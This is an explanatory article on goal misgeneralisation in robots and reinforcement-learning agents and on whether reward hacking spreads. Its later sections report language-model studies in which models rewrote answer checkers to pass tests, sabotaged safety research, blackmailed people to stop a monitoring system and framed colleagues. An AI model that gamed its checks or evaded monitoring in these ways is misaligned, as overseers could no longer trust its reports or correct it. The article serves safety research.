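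OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes when playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that language models could not control a humanoid without a separate, pretrained controller.

Handling household objects was much harder. Together, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine. Robots that practised on real laundry, however, can fold it for hours. The language models used their knowledge of melodies, sums and programming in a new body, but so far that knowledge has not replaced practice with cloth and dishes.

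### Tests that make a robot look more adaptable

A robot can score almost perfectly on a standard test and fail when someone moves the camera. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared simulated policies that had learned by imitation rather than practice. They tested the policies on LIBERO, a widely used set of tasks, and on a version of it with seven kinds of change.

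| Policy | Standard test | Camera moved | New starting pose | New layout | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 74.2% | 69.6% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 18.8% | 45.7% | 62.7% | 49.1% |
| The study's basic policy | 96.7% | 48.2% | 51.4% | 71.3% | 71.8% |

The three policies score about the same on the standard test, with Fast-WAM slightly ahead, but Fast-WAM performs worst overall under the changes. Averages can also mislead. The study's basic policy still succeeded 96 percent of the time in new lighting, so a test that changed only the lighting would have made it seem very robust.

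Liu and colleagues did not move the camera in their tests, so their results don't show whether practice would help a robot cope with a new camera position. It may not help much, since practice added only 2 points in the rerun when the scene looked different. A robot that practised with several camera positions might do better.

The choice of objects also affects the result. Liu and colleagues tested nine new objects over many episodes. If success rates typically vary by 25 percentage points from one object to another, an average over nine objects has a standard error of

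25 / √9 ≈ 8 percentage points

as an estimate for new objects in general, however many times the robot tries each one. Testing both policies on the same objects makes the comparison between them more reliable, but a kitchen full of other objects could still produce quite different success rates.

On real robots, the test conditions can change during training, so the reward can rise even if the policy hasn't improved. In one of Humanoid's runs, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. The company was also using the original policy in about a tenth of the episodes, and that policy's reward rose just as much, so the increase came from the task becoming easier and practice had made no real difference.

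## Which goal the robot pursues when conditions change

Suppose a robot arm has practised fetching a cup from a shelf, and the cup always stood at the right-hand end. Then its owner puts the cup in the middle. The arm might fumble and drop the cup, an ordinary loss of skill. Or it might reach smoothly to the right-hand end, pick up the sugar bowl that now stands there and deliver that. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. The robot keeps its skill in new conditions but uses it to pursue the wrong goal, even though the reward in training was correct.

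If the reward was flawed, the robot might also exploit that flaw in new tasks. For example, an arm that learned to fool its camera judge while fetching cups might try to fool the judge when it folds towels.

### Two goals that earn the same reward

Suppose the arm earns 1 point for each cup it delivers, and the cup is at the right-hand end in all 10,000 episodes. A policy that reaches for the cup and a policy that reaches for the right-hand end both earn 10,000 points. They make the same movements, so the update strengthens the same actions. The network learns whichever goal is easier for it, and reaching in a fixed direction may well be easier than recognising a cup.

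If the cup is elsewhere in a fraction α of the episodes, the policy that always goes right earns 1 − α points on average. When α is 0.02, it earns 0.98 points instead of 1, a difference that imperfect training can easily fail to remove.

Continuing to calculate the reward in the owner's kitchen would distinguish this from reward hacking. The robot would get 0 for the sugar bowl, whereas a robot that fools its judge would still get 1.

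### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level and was the only source of reward. The levels varied, so the agent had to learn to play well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

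A success rate can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels. A baseline agent did almost as well, at 55.5 percent, because the coin often lies on the way.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, and the agent went for the coin far more often. More randomisation helped further. But in a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

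In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases. In a third game, it earned points only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It had trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, although half were useless.

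The CoinRun agent's value function, which was separate from its policy, had learned a different wrong goal. It gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest values just in front of the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far. Engineers who inspect a robot's value function to find its goal could therefore be misled about what its policy will do.

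### What counts as a goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem for any learning system. In the new conditions, the system's behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal, but does fit another goal that also fitted its behaviour in training. The system must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further training would be enough for it to do the task well. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

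Their main example is an agent in a simulated landscape that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a partner always took the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that took a wrong route. The agent followed the new partner too and collected repeated penalties, although its inputs included the rewards it had just received. When they instead turned its camera image upside down, the agent lost its skill and got stuck, which did less harm because an agent that stands still collects no penalties.

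Two of the paper's other examples resemble robot practice. An agent that trained in episodes of 25 steps learned to collect shields, because monsters were nearly always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples, its only source of reward. Training with episodes of 100 steps fixed this. Another agent learned to chop trees in an environment that was never reset. As its skill improved, it cut down almost all the trees, then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. A robot that practises without resets could change its surroundings in the same way.

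*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* criticises both groups for not specifying how low the reward must be for the behaviour to count as a failure. This omission hardly matters for the sugar bowl, but it would matter for an arm that brings the right cup nine times out of ten.

### Which goal an agent learns

These examples show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but they don't let us predict which goal it will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Some agents trained with one target, such as a red cross, and others with two targets in succession. The researchers then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never pursued, and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

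They tested whether these choices were consistent by giving every object a score for each agent. The chance of choosing object A over object B is then

1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If a red cross scores 1 point more than a red ring, and the red ring scores 1 point more than a black ring, the agent should choose the red cross over the red ring 73 percent of the time and over the black ring 88 percent of the time. Scores calculated from some pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the other pairs. Training did not require this consistency, so describing these agents by their goals has some predictive value.

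Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line followed colour instead. There seems to be no general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

Goals from the first stage of training also lasted into the second. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent learned to pursue that feature more strongly and learned less about new features. An agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would mostly learn to pursue crosses. Reversing the order of the targets could change the result considerably. Robots also train in stages, usually with demonstrations first and practice later, so a mistaken goal from the demonstrations could survive the practice. But Brown and Young used rewards in both stages and studied only mazes.

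### Searching for the revealing cases

If the cup moved often enough in practice, the arm would have to learn about cups. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested how often is enough in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In two of their three maze games, ordinary random variation worked only when about 10 percent of the levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In the third, 1 percent was enough. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

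Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a situation and the return the policy gets there. For an arm that always goes right, the regret is 0 when the cup is at the right-hand end and 1 when it is in the middle. When α is 0.02, the average regret over episodes is only 0.02. A training program that searches for the situations with the highest regret will select those with the cup in the middle and make the arm practise on them.

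They proved that this works in the ideal case. If training minimises the worst regret and gets within ε of the lowest possible value, the policy loses at most ε in any situation the program can generate. A policy that comes within ε of the best average return, however, can still pursue the wrong goal if the situations that would reveal it make up a share of ε or less.

In the experiments, regret-based training usually needed fewer revealing levels. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, every version worked when 1 percent of levels were revealing. But in the keys and chests game, one version did worse than ordinary variation because it used the agent's own attempts to estimate the best possible return, and the estimate was wrong. When the researchers supplied the exact best return, the same version worked with as few as one revealing level in 100,000.

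The method needs a way to create situations that reveal which goal the robot is pursuing, and a reward that is still correct in them. A simulator can put a cup anywhere on a shelf, for example, but only if someone thought to vary the cup's position.

### Arms that reach for where an object used to be

No published study seems to show goal misgeneralisation in a robot arm trained by practice, either in a realistic physics simulation or on hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin example to explain the idea. The closest robot cases are simulated arms that learned from demonstrations.

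In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models on tasks in which the requested object had swapped places with another, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five models almost always closed it where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, also usually closed it there, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

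The researchers also kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. Three models still went to the location for the scene's original task. Physical Intelligence's three models, including π0.5, did respond to the new instruction, but mostly by going to where the requested object had been in training.

In π0.5, the part of the network that processes the object's name responded to the object's new position, so the model had located it. The instruction influences the arm's movements by two routes, one through the camera images and one directly. With both routes open, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts, by a stricter count that left out ambiguous cases. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, so an ordinary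 test would not have exposed the problem. On a larger test with moved objects, strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one, without retraining, raised task success from 16.6 to 40.8 percent.

This arguably meets Shah and colleagues' definition, since the model could reach the object and used its skill to go elsewhere. But a simpler explanation is enough. The instruction predicted the place in the demonstrations, and the network learned that link. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces it to training data made up of separate collections that each have little variety. If one laboratory recorded only cups on white tables and another only towels on wooden ones, a network trained on both collections could predict the task from the table alone.

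Other failures fit the same explanation. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), robots asked for an absent object tended to pick up whatever was in front of them. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes scores above 90 percent on a standard robot test largely to memorisation. None of these tests checked whether an arm would find new routes to the wrong object around unfamiliar obstacles, as the CoinRun agent did to reach the end of the level. If an arm did this, describing it as pursuing a goal would add to the explanation.

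The remedy is also much the same under either description. *RageVLA* (2026) describes training data in which every object has a random position and orientation, so an object's identity no longer predicts its position. The policy trained on this data, which also receives the objects' positions as an input, lost far less of its performance than π0.5 as objects moved further from their usual places. The OpenVLA policy that practised with varied positions also coped well when an object moved. During practice, it would have lost reward if it had always reached for the same place.

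### Whether reward becomes the goal

A robot that brings the sugar bowl is not pursuing its reward. Some researchers think this is normal. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. The cup arm, for example, could be tested with a button that adds a point to its score. Turner argues that common training methods such as PPO don't generally produce reward optimisers.

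The update strengthens whatever the arm did before receiving a reward, so it hasn't strengthened pressing the button if the arm has never pressed it. The policy also doesn't usually take the reward as an input, so engineers can stop calculating it once practice ends and the arm will still fetch cups. The argument is weaker if the arm bumps into the button during practice, because the update will then strengthen pressing it like any other rewarded action.

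The main objection to Turner's claim is that it applies to too few systems. A later discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, records Gwern Branwen's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. A program that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward clearly optimizes for reward, and some robots plan this way inside a learned world model. A policy that receives its own past rewards as input, as VLRLA's does, could also learn to use them to guide its actions. Turner limits the essay to simpler methods, so part of the dispute is about which methods will matter.

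The experiments fit Turner's view but don't prove it. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin, the only thing that had ever earned it points. The agent with the misleading partner could see its penalties and still didn't change its behavior. However, neither agent had to choose between the task and the reward, as Turner's test requires.

A robot that pursues reward would exploit any weakness it noticed in a new judge, whereas a robot that has only learned habits would repeat the tricks that worked during practice.

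### Whether reward hacking spreads

The direct evidence on this comes from language models. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the checker to accept anything. Of eight models trained directly with this reward, two learned to cheat. The researchers then trained the others on 15,599 worked examples, about 1.2 percent of which contained cheating, before reinforcement learning. Most then began to cheat during reinforcement learning, one of them on 96 percent of the puzzles. The cheating also appeared on ordinary programming problems outside the training set. One Llama model almost never cheated, even after seeing the examples.

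How far reward hacking spreads beyond the exploits used in training depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. After training on some of the exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used the other exploits more often, whether or not anyone asked them to. Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to hack.

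In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of low-stakes cheating. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the models then found new hacks in new settings, and some also misbehaved in ways unrelated to cheating on tasks. Researchers call this wider change emergent misalignment.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known case in November 2025. Their models learned about possible hacks from documents or instructions, then practised on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the hacks worked. The models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users in separate tests. The most reliable remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to change the instructions during training so that they described hacking as acceptable. The models still hacked, but they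 did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 103 programming problems whose tests required wrong answers, so an honest solution would fail. The model learned to cheat nearly every time. They measured misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, using tests that included chances to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and to frame a colleague. The five ordinary training runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With instructions that called hacking "aligned behavior in this case", the scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

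The researchers also tried to teach the same lesson in advance, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model came to describe hacking favourably, but it was more misaligned after practice than before, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. Its descriptions of hacking were therefore a poor guide to how training would change it.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, found weaker effects when they trained four open models for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of the models learned to hack, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. Among the models that had learned about the hacks from documents, average misalignment rates were between 6 and 13 percent. Much of this came from one test, in which one model framed a colleague 65 percent of the time. Changing the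 instructions gave no clear benefit, but that comparison used only one run for each wording. Jose and Stastny used five runs per condition, so their study is better evidence that the instructions can help, at least for one model.

Most published rates also depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied training on examples in *An Emergent Mirage* and found that both the misalignment and its apparent cure were sensitive to superficial features of the data. Much of the rapid cure disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

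The instructions may have this effect because a model told to hack doesn't need to change its general character as much to score well. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes this explanation for training on examples, and adds that the model may learn to show the behaviour only when something triggers it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports that concern, finding that the suppressed behaviour came back more strongly when prompts put a model into an internal state like the one it was in during training.

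### What would have to hold for a robot

Cheating could spread in a robot only after practice had rewarded a trick. This has already happened in simulation, where a robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping it. In the simplest case, the trick could then spread to other tasks without the robot having any concept of cheating. A network that controls the hand in several tasks might make the same movement whenever the camera is in the same place.

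The wider spread seen in language models probably also requires the network to connect the trick with a general notion such as deceiving a judge. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about cheating, and their internal signals suggest such connections. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), researchers pushed a model's signals towards reward hacking, and the model also became less honest. A policy trained from scratch on joint angles has no such notions.

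A trick learned in one task might affect how a vision-language-action model behaves in others, because the model is built on one that learned from text. But robot training can damage what that earlier model learned. In π0, the network's response to an object's name no longer followed the object when it moved, though in π0.5 it still did. If robot training weakens what the model learned about the word "cup", it may also weaken what it learned about cheating. Several of the practice methods also leave the large model unchanged and train only a small network for one task, so a trick has little chance to affect anything else.

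Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a robot policy. The nearest work is *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026). A direct test would have a vision-language-action model practise one task with a judge it can fool, then give it other tasks whose judges have different weaknesses. A second copy would practise with an instruction that permits fooling the judge.

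The results from language models apply more directly to robots controlled by a language model that writes programs, like the one that folded towels after practising in simulation. Such a model works with code and written instructions, much as the models in these experiments did. If it could also edit the program that checks for success, it would have the same opportunity to cheat.
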